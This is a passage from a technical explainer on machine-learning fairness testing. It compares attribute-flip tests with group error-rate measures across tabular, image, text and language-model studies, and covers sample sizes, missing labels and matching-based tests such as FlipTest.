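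## Experiments that measured both kinds of fairness on the same models

A group-blind classifier scores zero on the attribute-flip test by definition, so running the test on one is unnecessary. But many real models take as input the sensitive attribute, or text and photographs that reveal it. If flip results and group gaps rose and fell together in these models, the test could still give a rough warning of group discrimination. Several teams have measured both on the same models.

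### Tables of personal data

Zhang and Sun (2022), in *Adaptive Fairness Improvement Based on Causality Analysis*, trained a neural network on each of four standard datasets: Adult income, German Credit, COMPAS, and Bank Marketing, which records whether a bank's clients opened a term deposit. When they combined two attributes, they measured the gap as the largest difference between any two of the resulting groups.

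| Dataset and attribute | Selection-rate gap (points) | Causal discrimination score |
|---|---|---|
| Adult, sex | 24.9 | 10.3% |
| Adult, race | 11.9 | 11.7% |
| Adult, sex and race | 30.6 | 17.9% |
| German Credit, sex | 3.1 | 7.8% |
| German Credit, age | 9.5 | 15.0% |
| German Credit, sex and age | 13.3 | 17.2% |
| Bank Marketing, age | 4.7 | 1.4% |
| COMPAS, sex | 22.7 | 7.6% |
| COMPAS, race | 15.1 | 2.8% |
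| COMPAS, sex and race | 30.1 | 8.3% |

Du and Chen cite earlier work in which individual and group fairness were correlated, but across these ten rows the correlation is only about 0.3. A tester who ranked the models by causal discrimination score would place COMPAS by race among the least serious problems, although its group gap is five times that score.

Splitting the gap into a flip term and a feature term shows how much of it the test misses. The flip term can't exceed the share of people in the reference group whose decision would change if only their race changed. If 2.8% of all defendants are discriminatory instances, then the share is 2.8% or less in at least one of the two racial groups. With that group as the reference, the flip term accounts for at most 2.8 points of the gap and the other features for at least 12.3.

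This calculation assumes that Zhang and Sun measured the score on real people, although their definition also allows generated ones. The German Credit results suggest they used real people. They held back 30% of 600 records for testing, or 180 people, and the three German scores correspond to 14, 27 and 31 of them.

German Credit by sex showed the opposite pattern, with a score more than twice the group gap of 3.1 points. Changes in opposite directions may have cancelled out in the gap, as in the decision tree that Themis tested. But with only 180 people, a gap that small could easily be due to chance.

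None of these gaps is evidence of error by itself. On the Adult data, the network's gap by sex was 24.9 points, but even a perfect classifier would have a gap of about 20. Zhang and Sun report only overall accuracy (72.7% on COMPAS), so their results can't show whether the networks made more mistakes about one group.

They then tried nine ways to make the networks fairer. One, reweighing, gives some training records more weight than others so that the favourable outcome becomes equally common in every group. It improved group fairness in all ten rows but increased individual discrimination in eight.

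The way reweighing changes the odds may explain this. Suppose two groups are the same size, and the favourable outcome occurs in 60% of the first and 40% of the second. To bring both to 50%, reweighing in effect multiplies the odds of that outcome by 2/3 in the first group and by 3/2 in the second. If two people, one from each group, have identical features and a 50% chance of the outcome, the network trained on the reweighed data learns a 40% chance for the person in the first group and a 60% chance for the person in the second, so changing the group reverses the decision.

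Zhang and Sun didn't test this explanation, but another of their results fits it. Reject option classification deliberately favours the disadvantaged group in borderline cases, and it increased individual discrimination in all ten rows. However, a method that added a group-fairness constraint to the training objective improved both kinds of fairness in eight rows, so the two don't always conflict.

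The Disparate Impact Remover provides the most direct evidence that individual-fairness testing can miss group discrimination. It deletes the sensitive attributes by default and adjusts the other features. A network without race as an input has no discriminatory instances by race, so Zhang and Sun considered the individual-fairness score irrelevant and left the method out of this comparison. Yet the method was ineffective at improving group fairness by race on COMPAS.

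Features that correlate with group membership may explain the rest of the gap. *Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring* (2026) measured how much such features moved each person's score in a model trained on the Adult data. On average, they raised the favoured sex's scores by 7.49 points and lowered the other sex's by 7.95. The total difference of 15.44 points is close to the model's 17-point gap in selection rates, but the match is only suggestive because the first figure measures scores and the second measures decisions.

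### Photographs

A photograph has no field marked "sex" to change. In *Do Counterfactually Fair Image Classifiers Satisfy Group Fairness?*, Jung, Yu and colleagues (2026; work first presented at a conference in 2024) instead used image-editing software to alter features such as facial hair, jawline and hairline while keeping the rest of the face the same. They edited pictures from two collections of faces, CelebA and LFW. Five people then checked the results and kept 230 of 720 pairs from CelebA and 144 of 632 from LFW. Five other people judged that the edit had correctly changed the person's apparent sex in at least 96% of the remaining pairs.

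The CelebA classifiers predicted whether a person had blond hair. Jung and colleagues measured how often the prediction differed between the two images in an edited pair, and compared error rates for men and women on the original test photographs. They calculated the difference in error rates between the sexes separately for blond and non-blond people, and used the larger difference as the error-rate gap.

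| Training method (CelebA) | Accuracy | Pairs with different predictions | Error-rate gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 95.5% | 10.3% | 47.1 |
| Counterfactual pairing | 94.1% | 2.5% | 51.0 |
| Reweighing | 95.2% | 5.5% | 24.2 |
| Counterfactual knowledge distillation | 93.1% | 4.4% | 13.2 |

Counterfactual pairing penalises the model whenever it represents a photograph and its edited copy differently. It removed three quarters of the differences within pairs, but the error-rate gap grew from 47.1 to 51.0 points. For smile recognition on LFW, pairing cut the differences from 18.1% to 9.2%, but the gap rose from 7.7 to 8.7 points.

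Jung and colleagues blame this on attributes that are correlated with sex but not caused by it, such as hair length. Women in the photographs tend to have longer hair, but a beard or a jawline doesn't cause short hair, so a woman's photograph edited to show a man keeps her long hair. A classifier can therefore treat both pictures alike and still rely on hair length, which tends to differ between real men and women.

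They prove that this reliance limits the gap. Let X_Y be the part of the image that shows hair colour, and let X_G and X_G′ be two possible appearances of the hair's length. For a counterfactually fair classifier, under their causal model, the difference between the sexes in how often people with true label y receive prediction y′ is at most

Σ P(X_Y | Y = y) × max | P(Ŷ = y′ | X_Y, X_G) − P(Ŷ = y′ | X_Y, X_G′) |

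where the sum runs over the possible appearances of hair colour, and the maximum over pairs of hair lengths. Because the classifier ignores the edited features, only hair length can make its predictions differ between men and women whose hair colour looks the same. If changing the length never changes a prediction, the limit is zero. If it often does, the limit is high, although the actual gap may be smaller.

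To check this, they edited hair length in the test photographs, which changed 15.3% of the ordinary model's predictions and 20.4% of those from the model trained with pairing. They argue that this happens because sex and hair length are both easy clues to hair colour, and a model that can't use one relies more on the other. So training a model to pass a test of counterfactual fairness can widen the gap between groups.

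Their remedy, counterfactual knowledge distillation, starts with an ordinary model, called the teacher. The method averages the teacher's internal representations of each photograph and its edited twin, then trains a second model to produce that average for both pictures. The shared target makes the second model treat the pair alike, and it also carries over the teacher's weaker reliance on hair length. The error-rate gap fell to 13.2 points on CelebA and 1.9 on LFW, but accuracy also fell by about two points on each. Hair length now changed 10.9% of the CelebA predictions.

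The pair measurements are rough, since 2.5% of 230 pairs is about six pairs. The error-rate gaps come from the much larger original test set. Jung and colleagues found the same pattern in a synthetic experiment, where they added two kinds of visual noise to small pictures of animals and vehicles, one standing in for sex and the other for hair length. When the two kinds of noise usually occurred together, pairing reduced the changed predictions from 17.9% to 2.1% but increased the error-rate gap from 27.5 to 33.2 points. Distillation reduced the gap to 7.3 points.

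### Biographies and online comments

*Addressing Both Statistical and Causal Gender Fairness in NLP Models* (Chen, Ji and Evans, 2024) compares the two kinds of fairness in models that process text. Its main dataset contains nearly 400,000 online biographies with the job titles removed, and the model has to predict each person's occupation from 28 options.

They began with a simple model that adds up a weight for each word. When they set the weights of explicitly gendered words such as "he" and "she" to zero, swapping those words could no longer change a prediction. The *causal gap*, the average difference in accuracy between the female and male versions of the same biographies, was therefore zero for every occupation. The *statistical gap*, the difference in accuracy between real women and real men in the same occupation, remained for most occupations because other words in the biographies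 still differed by gender.

Chen, Ji and Evans then trained BERT, a larger language model, in several ways. Gender-swap training adds a copy of each biography with the gendered words exchanged. Oversampling repeats examples from under-represented groups, undersampling discards examples from over-represented ones, and reweighting changes how much each example counts. The table gives typical gaps across the 28 occupations, calculated as root mean squares.

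| Training method | Accuracy | Statistical gap (points) | Causal gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95.6% | 7.5 | 1.46 |
| Gender-swap | 95.7% | 6.5 | 0.14 |
| Oversampling | 95.7% | 6.2 | 0.81 |
| Undersampling | 95.0% | 5.3 | 0.60 |
| Reweighting | 95.5% | 4.6 | 0.38 |
| Undersampling and gender-swap | 95.1% | 4.7 | 0.13 |
| Reweighting and gender-swap | 95.8% | 4.6 | 0.15 |

Gender-swap training removed about 90% of the causal gap but only 13% of the statistical gap. The 13% reduction was well within the variation between training runs. A developer who tested the model only with swapped pronouns would have thought the problem was almost solved. Resampling and reweighting reduced both gaps. Combining reweighting with gender-swap training did about as well on each measure as the better of the two methods alone, with no loss of accuracy.

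Women were sometimes at a disadvantage on one measure and at an advantage on the other. With ordinary training, one model recognised real female DJs 11.5 points less often than male ones, but swapping the gendered words gave women an advantage of 0.8 points. For pastors, real women did slightly better than men, but women were 8.8 points behind when the gendered words were swapped.

In a second task, detecting toxic comments that mention women or men, gender-swap training and oversampling each improved one kind of fairness but worsened the other. With ordinary training, BERT flagged comments about women 2.8 points less often than comments about men (the group gap), but changing the gendered words in a comment from male to female raised the share flagged by 0.9 points (the swap gap). Gender-swap training reduced the swap gap to 0.25 but increased the group gap to 3.0. Oversampling reduced the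 group gap to 1.2 but increased the swap gap to 1.3. Combining the two methods reduced the group gap to 2.1 and the swap gap to 0.2.

Closing the first gap completely wouldn't have been an improvement, because the training labels also differ by gender. Annotators marked 10.0% of the comments about women as toxic and 12.1% of those about men. A model that agreed with every label would have a gap of about 2.1 points, so most of the original 2.8-point gap came from the difference in base rates.

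### Language models

Audits of large language models commonly change a name or gender in a case description and count how often the model's answer changes. *EQUITRIAGE* (Young and Matthews, 2026) applied both this kind of test and group fairness measures to five models, none of them among the strongest of late 2026. The models read descriptions of real emergency patients, with invented first names, and assigned each patient an urgency level from 1 (most urgent) to 5. The descriptions of 9,346 patients also had a second version with the other gender and a new name.

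Young and Matthews also ran a "blind" condition without the name, age or gender. The two versions of each case should then be identical, so any difference between the answers comes from randomness in the model or its servers.

| Model | Answer changed with gender and name | Answer changed in the blind condition | Gender gap in levels 1 and 2 (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3-Flash | 11.7% | 0.5% | 2.1 |
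| Nemotron-3-Super | 43.8% | 63.5% | 0.7 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 12.0% | 11.9% | 2.4 |
| Mistral-Small-3.2 | 12.7% | 13.5% | 0.2 |
| GPT-4.1-Nano | 9.9% | 4.8% | 0.4 |

For Nemotron, DeepSeek and Mistral, the answer changed about as often, or more often, in the blind condition, where there was no gender to change. Their flip rates alone therefore don't establish that the flip test found serious problems the group measure missed. *Instability Floors* (2026), a study of medical language models, warns that "a flip rate is not a disparity estimate" and recommends running each case repeatedly with nothing altered. The direction of the changes is better evidence. When DeepSeek's answers differed, it gave the female version the less urgent level 2.15 times as often as the male version, compared with a ratio of 1.00 in the blind condition.

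The small group gaps also need careful interpretation. Young and Matthews appear to have calculated them from the original and altered cases together. If so, each patient counts once as a woman and once as a man, so the two groups have identical symptoms. The feature term is then zero by construction, and the group gap is just the average effect of changing gender and name. The study shows that changes in opposite directions can cancel out in the totals, but it can't establish whether the models make more mistakes about real women than about real men.

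To measure group fairness, a test must let each group keep its own features. In *Evaluating the Promise and Pitfalls of LLMs in Hiring Decisions*, Anzenberg, Samajpati and colleagues (2025) removed names and other personal details from about 10,000 real pairs of candidates and jobs, then had nine language models score them. For each model, they divided the lowest selection rate of any racial group by the highest. The ratios ranged from 0.64 to 0.81; in American employment law, a ratio below 0.8 is a common warning sign. GPT-4o selected 76.6% of Asian candidates, 68.5% of white candidates and 59.3% of Native American candidates.

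Anzenberg and colleagues didn't run an identity-swap test, but *Command A* (2025), a report on a language model for businesses, includes one for a model with nearly the same name as one of theirs. It reports that changing race in a hiring task affected none of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's answers in the typical test. Anzenberg and colleagues found a race ratio of 0.684 for the model they list as "Claude 3.5 v2". Together the two results look like the blind spot, with no response to race and a large group gap. However, the tasks differed, the model versions may have differed too, and differences in qualifications could explain some of the gap. Anzenberg and colleagues also work for a company whose own hiring model had the best ratio in their study, at 0.957.

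*PopResume* (Yu, Park and Moon, 2026) comes closer to comparing the two kinds of fairness within one model. Yu and colleagues generated 60,884 résumés that follow American population statistics, so education, experience, names and places of residence vary realistically with gender and race. Language models, some of which could also read images, scored each résumé from 0 to 100. The researchers then estimated how much of the effect of gender or race on the scores came through qualifications, how much through names and addresses, and how much was direct.

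The study analysed 120 combinations of model, occupation, résumé format and attribute. In six, the attribute had a significant effect through qualifications, but its direct effect and its effect through names and addresses were both negligible. An identity swap that leaves education and experience unchanged would find nothing in those six. In another six, the direct and indirect effects cancelled out, so a comparison of average scores would find nothing, although the swap might detect an effect.

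Yu and colleagues found a direct effect in 49 of the 80 combinations where the résumé stated neither gender nor race. This is puzzling because they generated each résumé only from the listed attributes, so a model could learn someone's gender only through details such as the first name, which should count as an indirect effect. They grouped rare values into broader categories to make the estimation stable, which may have moved some of the effect of names into the direct estimate. They also had no information about who would do the job well, so their results cover the models' scores but not their mistakes.

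Clues to group membership don't always lead to a gap in outcomes between groups. *Beyond the Name* (2026) found that language models could often infer ethnicity from the prose of résumés without names, but detected no effect of ethnicity on shortlisting. Most of the models shortlisted everybody, so their decisions had no differences to measure. On a 100-point suitability scale, any common effect of ethnicity was below 0.13 points.

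### Whether unbalanced samples caused the gaps

These studies show that flip results and group gaps can differ widely, but they provide much less evidence that unbalanced samples are the reason. In Zhang and Sun's datasets, the groups differ in base rates and features as well as size. The labels may also be biased, especially in COMPAS, where Zhang and Sun describe the task as predicting whether a person's recidivism risk score is high. If that description is accurate, their network learned to reproduce another program's risk ratings.

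Changing the weights of the training examples narrowed the gaps in the photographs and biographies. On CelebA, reweighing cut the error-rate gap by about half, from 47.1 to 24.2 points. However, reweighing mainly changes how often each label goes with each group, so it would also help if the groups were equally large and only their labels differed. In Jung and colleagues' synthetic pictures, both groups are about the same size, but the link between noise and label gives them very different base rates. A large error-rate gap still appeared, so a gap of this kind is not enough to infer a shortage of minority examples.

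Chen, Ji and Evans also found that a model's advantage for women in an occupation tended to rise with women's share of that occupation's training biographies. An unbalanced sample would produce this pattern, but other differences between occupations could also explain it, and there were exceptions. For example, far more of the pastors were men, yet the model recognised female pastors slightly more often than male ones. Outsiders know too little about the commercial language models' training data to attribute a gap to its composition.

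The experiments on training-set share varied the mix directly but reported accuracy and group gaps, so they don't show how a flip score changes with the mix. A better experiment would vary the mix and measure both kinds of fairness. The researcher would start from a population with accurate labels and equal base rates, and would control how differently the features predict the outcome in each group. The researcher would then vary the minority's share of the sample with its number of records fixed, and then the number with the share fixed. Every model would be evaluated on the same test set, using an attribute-flip test and each group's selection and error rates. Further runs would add biased labels or unequal base rates, one at a time.

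A particularly important experiment would compare groups whose features predict the outcome in the same way. If the gap between the groups still grew as the number of minority records fell, the cause would be variance. If the gap appeared only when the groups needed different rules, the cause would be the majority's influence on a shared rule.

The models should include some that take group membership as an input, because the flip score of a group-blind model is already known. In the earlier example of finance graduates and engineers, each group's better hires studied a different subject, and the minority is 5% of the sample. Suppose the employer trains a decision tree that takes group membership as an input but must keep at least 50 past cases in every branch.

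| | 1,000 past cases | 10,000 past cases |
|---|---|---|
| Minority engineers in the sample | 25 | 250 |
| Rule the tree learns | Hire finance graduates | Hire finance graduates from the majority and engineers from the minority |
| Wrong decisions, majority | 10% | 10% |
| Wrong decisions, minority | 90% | 10% |
| Causal discrimination score | 0% | 100% |

With 1,000 cases, the tree separates the two subjects but can't then separate the groups, because a branch of 25 people is too small. With 10,000 cases, it can also separate the groups, which removes the 80-point error-rate gap but raises the causal discrimination score from zero to its maximum, because changing anyone's group now reverses the decision. In this population, a falling causal discrimination score would indicate growing harm to the minority. An experiment of the kind described above could show how often this happens in real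 data.

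## Tests that can find the harm, and what they need

A lender can check whether its classifier makes more mistakes on the minority by running it on applicants whose true outcomes are known and comparing the two groups' error rates. For the credit-record classifier, the error rate is 14% for the majority and 58% for the minority, a gap that the attribute-flip test missed. Getting the data is the hard part, because the applicants must be real and the tester must know each one's group and true outcome. An attribute-flip test can use invented applicants.

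### Counting errors in each group

The tester first has to decide which errors to count. *KAISEN* (Roy, Girmachew and Chavan, 2026) bases the choice on the harm each mistake does. When a hospital predicts which patients will need readmission, a missed patient goes home without extra support, while a false alarm mostly wastes staff time, so the paper gives priority to missed cases. For loans, the equivalent of a missed case is a wrongful refusal. The tester therefore compares approval rates among people who would repay, which in the credit example are 87% for the majority and 24% for the minority.

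The formula that Themis uses for its margin of error, solved for the number of people needed, is

n = z² × p(1 − p) / m²

where p is the expected rate, m is the margin and z is 1.96 for 95% confidence. Suppose a lender expects to approve about 80% of creditworthy minority applicants and wants to measure this rate to within 5 percentage points. It needs 1.96² × 0.8 × 0.2 / 0.05², or about 246 people, all of them minority members who would repay. If the minority makes up 5% of applicants and 74% of its members would repay, only 3.7% of random applicants qualify. The lender would need about 6,650 applicants to find 246 such people.

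A shortage of minority records in the training data also weakens the test, because developers usually hold back some of the same records for testing. If the lender held back a fifth of its 10,000 past cases, the test set would include about 100 minority members, 74 of them creditworthy. For a rate near 80%, that gives a margin of error of about 9 percentage points. The lender could detect a difference between 87% and 24% but could easily miss a gap of 5 points. It can fix this by oversampling the minority. If it sampled only minority applicants, it would need about 330 to find 246 who are creditworthy, which would reduce the margin to about 5 points.

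Singh, Xia and colleagues (2023), in *A Brief Tutorial on Sample Size Calculations for Fairness Audits*, work out the best split between groups when the aim is to detect a gap. For an 80% chance of detecting it at the usual 5% significance level, the smallest total sample is

n = [ (1.96 + 0.84) × (σ₁ + σ₂) / gap ]²

where σ₁ and σ₂ measure how much the result varies within each group. For selection rates, σ² is p(1 − p). For approval rates among creditworthy people, it is p(1 − p) divided by the creditworthy share of the group, because nobody else in the sample counts. Each group's share of the sample should be proportional to its σ. When the two rates are similar, that means roughly half each, however small the minority is in the population.

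One worked example is a model that uses American census data to predict whether someone earns more than $50,000. It recognised 79% of white high earners and 68% of Black high earners. Detecting this gap takes 1,379 people, while detecting the model's 9-point gap in selection rates takes 855. Because Black people made up only 7% of the data, a random sample would need about 3,200 people, instead of 855, to detect the selection-rate gap. Small gaps need large samples, and detecting the 3-point difference between the groups in the model's accuracy on low earners takes 6,540 people.

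A test that finds no significant gap may have missed one. Roy and colleagues list three explanations for a clean audit: there is no gap, the audit examined the wrong features, or the group was too small to show anything. The result looks the same in each case. They audited models on simulated patients, divided into groups in 15 different ways. The number of significant results for each division had a correlation of only 0.56 with the size of the gap, but 0.78 with the gap divided by the smallest one the audit could have detected. An audit report should therefore state the smallest detectable gap. Singh and colleagues also suggest that companies auditing their own models might reverse the burden of proof and treat a model as unfair until the data show otherwise.

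### Groups too small to test

Combining attributes such as sex, race and age quickly produces very small groups. Ferrara, Cozzi and colleagues (2025), in *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness*, calculate when a group is too small to show a significant difference in selection rates. If a classifier refuses half of all applicants, a group of 10 needs at least 9 refusals to show a significant disadvantage. If it refuses 90%, a group of fewer than 35 can't show one even if the classifier refuses every member. At that refusal rate, 34 refusals in a row would happen by chance 2.8% of the time, above the 2.5% allowed for each direction in a two-sided test.

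Ferrara and colleagues object to fixed limits on the gap, such as 20 points, because they apply equally to a group of 10 and a group of 10,000. They use a standard large-sample test when the group and everyone outside it each have at least 30 approvals and 30 refusals. For smaller groups they use a Bayesian method, which starts from a neutral assumption about the rates and updates it with the counts.

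Even a recent audit can rely on very few people. *Same Model, Different People* (2026) compares by race how well models predict the readmission of diabetes patients, but two of the groups had only 43 and 31 readmissions. With 31 cases, the margin of error for a rate near 50% is about 18 percentage points. Of the paper's 17 pass-or-fail verdicts with margins of error that included the pass mark, 6 changed when the same models ran under different numerical settings, while none of the 43 clearer verdicts did.

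The choice of statistical test also matters. *FairTree* (2026) describes an audit that searches for subgroups with unusually large errors. In simulations with 500 people, a permutation test, which shuffles the group labels to see what chance alone would produce, rarely detected the gap in errors. A fluctuation test, which looks for a shift in the errors when people are sorted by an attribute, usually detected it, even when the minority was 20% of the sample.

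### Missing and wrong outcomes

Anyone counting the lender's errors has to account for the applicants it refused, since there is no record of whether they would have repaid. *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* (2026) warns against measuring disparities only among the people a decision-maker accepted. In the credit example, the lender accepts only applicants with a formal record, and 90% of those it accepts repay in both groups. Its repayment records would show no difference between the groups, although it refuses three quarters of the creditworthy minority applicants.

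A lender can fill in the missing outcomes with a model's predictions, but the model's errors then distort the measured gap. Suppose the lender's unbalanced sample leads it to assume that 25% of all applicants without a record would repay. It would then estimate that it approves 85% of creditworthy majority applicants and 48% of creditworthy minority applicants, a gap of 37 points instead of 63.

Lending to a random sample of the refused applicants would be more reliable. By lending to 323 minority applicants who have no record, the lender could estimate that group's repayment rate to within 5 points. About 97 of them would default, costing the lender money, but the other 226 would repay.

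Recorded outcomes can also be wrong. Suppose the lender's files list every minority member without a record as a defaulter, including the 70% who repaid. Every minority member whom the files show as creditworthy then has a record, so the measured approval rate for this group is 100%, compared with 87% for the majority. Counting errors from these files would make the classifier appear to favour the minority.

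Even random errors in recorded outcomes tend to distort test results more for small groups. Adebayo, Hall and colleagues (2023), in *Quantifying and mitigating the impact of label errors on model disparity metrics*, switched up to 30% of the outcomes in test data and left the models unchanged. In every dataset, calibration error, the mismatch between predicted probabilities and actual frequencies, changed by a larger percentage for the smallest group than for the largest.

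Testers may not know which group each person belongs to. Wang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *AI Fairness Beyond Complete Demographics*, note that European data-protection law restricts the collection of data on ethnic origin, and that many people prefer not to disclose such details. Testers often infer the group from a proxy, such as where someone lives, but a weak proxy can make a gap between groups look larger or smaller than it is.

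Suppose a proxy puts 10% of the majority and 20% of the minority in the wrong group, regardless of their credit records. Because the majority is 19 times as large, 70% of the people whom the proxy assigns to the minority belong to the majority. The measured error rates are 27.0% for the supposed minority and 14.5% for the supposed majority, so the measured gap is 12.5 points instead of 44.

### Matching people across groups

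Some tests compare individuals but replace the altered copy with a realistic member of the other group. Black, Yeom and Fredrikson (2019), in *FlipTest*, choose the pairs by optimal transport, the method behind the earthmover distance. To compare women with men, for example, a tester would:

1. Choose a measure of how different two people's features are.
2. Pair each woman with a different man so that the total difference within pairs is as small as possible.
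3. Run the classifier on both members of each pair.
4. Count the women whom the classifier rejects while accepting their counterparts, and the women for whom the reverse is true.
5. List the features that differ most within these mismatched pairs, as clues to the cause.

Exact pairing is slow for large datasets, and the pairs can change drastically from one sample to another. Black and colleagues therefore train a neural network to generate an approximate counterpart for each person.

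When the groups are the same size and the pairing is exact, the selection-rate gap equals the difference between the two counts in step 4 divided by the number of pairs. The reason is the same as in the earthmover argument.

In the credit example, with 100 people from each group, 40 fewer minority members than majority members have a formal record. The pairing therefore has to match 40 minority members without a record to majority members with one. In each of these pairs, the classifier refuses the minority member and approves the majority member, so FlipTest finds the whole 40-point gap even though the classifier is group-blind.

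Amazon's SageMaker, a service for building machine-learning models, offers a simpler test. According to AWS's *Counterfactual Fliptest (FT)*, it looks at each member of the disadvantaged group and finds the k most similar members of the other group. It then computes

FT = (F⁺ − F⁻) / n

where F⁺ counts the disadvantaged people who got the unfavourable decision while their neighbours got the favourable one, F⁻ counts the reverse, and n is the size of the disadvantaged group.

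The change in the matching rule matters a great deal. Several people can share a neighbour, so the matching doesn't have to use every member of the other group. In the credit example, a minority member without a record has plenty of exact matches among majority members without one. The classifier refuses them all, and FT is zero. (Counterfactual situation testing avoids this by looking for neighbours of the person's imagined counterpart in the other group.)

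The table compares these tests on the credit-record classifier and on the earlier classifier that hires finance graduates. It shows the share of minority members who get a worse decision than their matches.

| | Credit records | Finance graduates |
|---|---|---|
| Attribute flip | 0% | 0% |
| Nearest neighbours | 0% | 0% |
| FlipTest, everyone | 40% | 0% |
| FlipTest, only people who deserve the favourable decision | 63% | 80% |

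In the hiring example, the same share of each group studied finance, so FlipTest pairs finance graduates with each other and finds nothing. But among people who would do well in the job, 90% of the minority are engineers and 90% of the majority are finance graduates. If the tester pairs only these people, 80% of the minority members are matched with someone from the other field, and FlipTest finds the gap. This requires true outcomes, as an error count does.

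Black and colleagues tried FlipTest on police data from Chicago, using a classifier they deliberately biased by making it rely on drug arrests. The classifier marked 3,683 Black people as high-risk, but it marked the white counterparts of 1,290 of them as low-risk. Only four pairs showed the reverse. FlipTest's list of differing features correctly pointed to drug arrests. On the law school survey that Kusner and colleagues used, FlipTest found 835 Black applicants with a worse prediction than their counterparts, compared with 811 when Black and colleagues generated the counterparts from a causal model.

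A mismatched pair isn't necessarily evidence of unfairness. In another experiment, one group had more past arrests, and the classifier used only past arrests. FlipTest flagged 2,572 of 10,000 people. FairTest, an older tool that looks for gaps among people with similar features, found a gap overall but a weaker one in every subgroup. Comparing people with similar numbers of arrests makes sense if past arrests are a good predictor of the outcome, but it hides the unfairness if police arrest one group more readily for the same behaviour.

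*Wasserstein projection distance for fairness testing of regression models* applies a related idea to models that predict a number, such as an exam grade. The tester chooses a group criterion, such as equal average predictions or equal average errors, and calculates how far the data would have to move for the model to meet it. People's features can change in this calculation, but not their groups. The statistic T is the square of the smallest such movement, and the tester checks whether it is larger than chance would explain. For a linear model and equal average predictions, the paper's formula simplifies to

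T = p₀ × p₁ × Δ² / ‖ρ‖²

where p₀ and p₁ are the groups' shares of the sample, Δ is the gap in average predictions, and ‖ρ‖ is the overall size of the model's weights. The product p₀ × p₁ is 0.25 for two equal groups but only 0.0475 for a 95/5 split. If predictions vary equally within both groups, a test sample with a 5% minority has to be about five times as large as a balanced one to detect the same gap.

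The paper applies the test to Portuguese secondary-school students, with gender left out of the training data, so an attribute flip would score zero. All six models still had significantly different average predictions for girls and boys in Portuguese, though not in mathematics. This version of the test doesn't use the students' actual grades, so it can't show whether the models were wrong or the girls did better. A significant gap can also be small. Five of the models predicted higher grades for girls, by 0.25 to 0.38 points on a 20-point scale, while the sixth predicted higher grades for boys by only 0.07 points, which was still significant.

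### Checking the training set

A developer with access to the training data can look for problems before training a model. The simplest check is to count the records in each group, since even a large dataset can contain few records from some groups. *A decomposition of Fisher’s information to inform sample size* discusses a model for predicting kidney injury, for which a standard calculation gives a minimum sample size of 511 patients. A random sample of that size would include about 370 white patients but only 40 Black and 13 Asian patients.

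Coverage checks extend this to combinations of features. *Assessing and Remedying Coverage for a Given Dataset* (Asudeh, Jin and Jagadish, 2018) calls a combination uncovered if fewer than a minimum number of records match it. The paper suggests a minimum of about 30 as a rule of thumb, but uses 10 to examine the COMPAS data by sex, age, race and marital status. Each category had enough records on its own, but the search found 65 uncovered combinations, 19 of which involved only two attributes. For example, only two of the 6,889 people were Hispanic and widowed, and both had reoffended several times. Someone who knows the subject has to review such a list, because some combinations are impossible or unimportant.

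Asudeh and colleagues then trained decision trees on data with 0, 20, 40, 60 or 80 Hispanic women and tested each tree on 20 other Hispanic women. Accuracy for the whole population stayed at 76%. Accuracy for Hispanic women was below 50% with none in the training data and improved as more were added, with smaller gains after about 40. Each woman in the test set accounts for 5 percentage points, so the exact figures for this group are unreliable, but overall accuracy clearly did not reflect how poorly the trees performed for Hispanic women.

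Counts and coverage cannot show whether two groups need different rules. The lender's training data include 400 minority members without a record, far more than the usual minimum, yet the classifier is wrong about 70% of them. A table of outcomes by group would be more useful here because it would show that the groups repay at different rates.

A low count can also be harmless. In one X-ray dataset, patients with medical support devices made up less than 20% of the original training data, but Alloula and colleagues found that increasing their share didn't improve the model's results for them. *Reliability Evaluation of Individual Predictions* (2022) adds that coverage checks miss unreliable predictions near the boundary between two decisions. The result of a coverage check also depends on how close another record must be to count as a neighbour.

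Retraining the model on a different mix of groups, as in the experiments described earlier, takes more computation, but it measures the effect of the mix directly. The developer should test minority shares across the whole range from 0% to 100%, because the lender in the credit example would see no change until the share passed 43%.

Alloula and colleagues suggest deciding which groups to investigate first by measuring how far apart the groups are in the model's internal representation. They advise against using the results to choose an exact ratio for the training data, such as 35% women and 65% men, because noise and other differences between groups would probably make it unreliable.

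### What equal group results can hide

A classifier can give two groups nearly equal results and still treat the people in them arbitrarily. Black and colleagues show this with invented job applicants who have only two features, work experience and hair length. The women tend to have longer hair, and the men tend to have more experience. A training method designed to equalise hiring rates produced a classifier that hired 27% of the men and 30% of the women. The ratio of these rates is 0.9, above the usual warning threshold of 0.8. But the classifier achieved this ratio by rewarding long hair, which it weighted slightly more than experience.

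Gender wasn't an input, so an attribute flip would find nothing wrong either. FlipTest compared 10,000 women with male counterparts. The classifier hired 1,215 women whose counterparts it rejected, and these women tended to have unusually long hair. It also rejected 715 women whose counterparts it hired, and they tended to have shorter hair and more experience than the average woman. The net difference is 5 percentage points rather than the actual 3 because the pairing was approximate. A formula like SageMaker's would reduce the 1,930 mismatches to a score of −0.05, so a tester should report both counts as well as the difference.

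A lender can also achieve equal error rates by making one group worse off, which philosophers call levelling down. To close the 63-point gap in approvals of creditworthy applicants, the lender could randomly refuse 72% of the majority applicants who have a record. It would then approve 24% of creditworthy applicants in each group. The majority's error rate would rise from 14% to 49%, and no minority applicant would benefit.

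A tester can detect levelling down by reporting each group's rate as well as the gap. A tester can also judge a model by how well it serves the worst-off group, an approach that Wang and colleagues include in their survey of fairness measures. The lender's random refusals wouldn't improve the model's score on that measure, because they wouldn't change the minority's results.

### How developers test for fairness in practice

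Many developers use much less formal methods. For *Software Fairness Testing in Practice* (2025), de Souza Santos, de Morais Leça and colleagues interviewed 22 people at a large South American software company in June and July 2024. They worked on four projects: translating sign language, modelling energy systems, using language models in education, and recognising faces. The interviews were short and covered only one company, and none of the projects was described as deciding on loans or jobs, so lenders and employers may work differently.

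The interviewees mostly checked whether the software worked for different kinds of people, whether it gave consistent results on unfamiliar inputs, and whether the training data were balanced. They had no standard procedure. Teams repeatedly adjusted a model and checked the results, or edited images and generated artificial data to represent people missing from the dataset. Some relied on general measures such as accuracy and precision, although one interviewee warned that accuracy can be misleading when the data are unbalanced. Data scientists and programmers did most of this work, with little involvement from professional testers.

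De Souza Santos and colleagues concluded that formal definitions such as equalised odds and counterfactual fairness had not become part of industry practice. Interviewees complained of tight deadlines, a lack of suitable tools and metrics, and too little fairness expertise on their teams. They also lacked data, and one said the team had too few records from under-represented groups to test how well the model worked for those groups.

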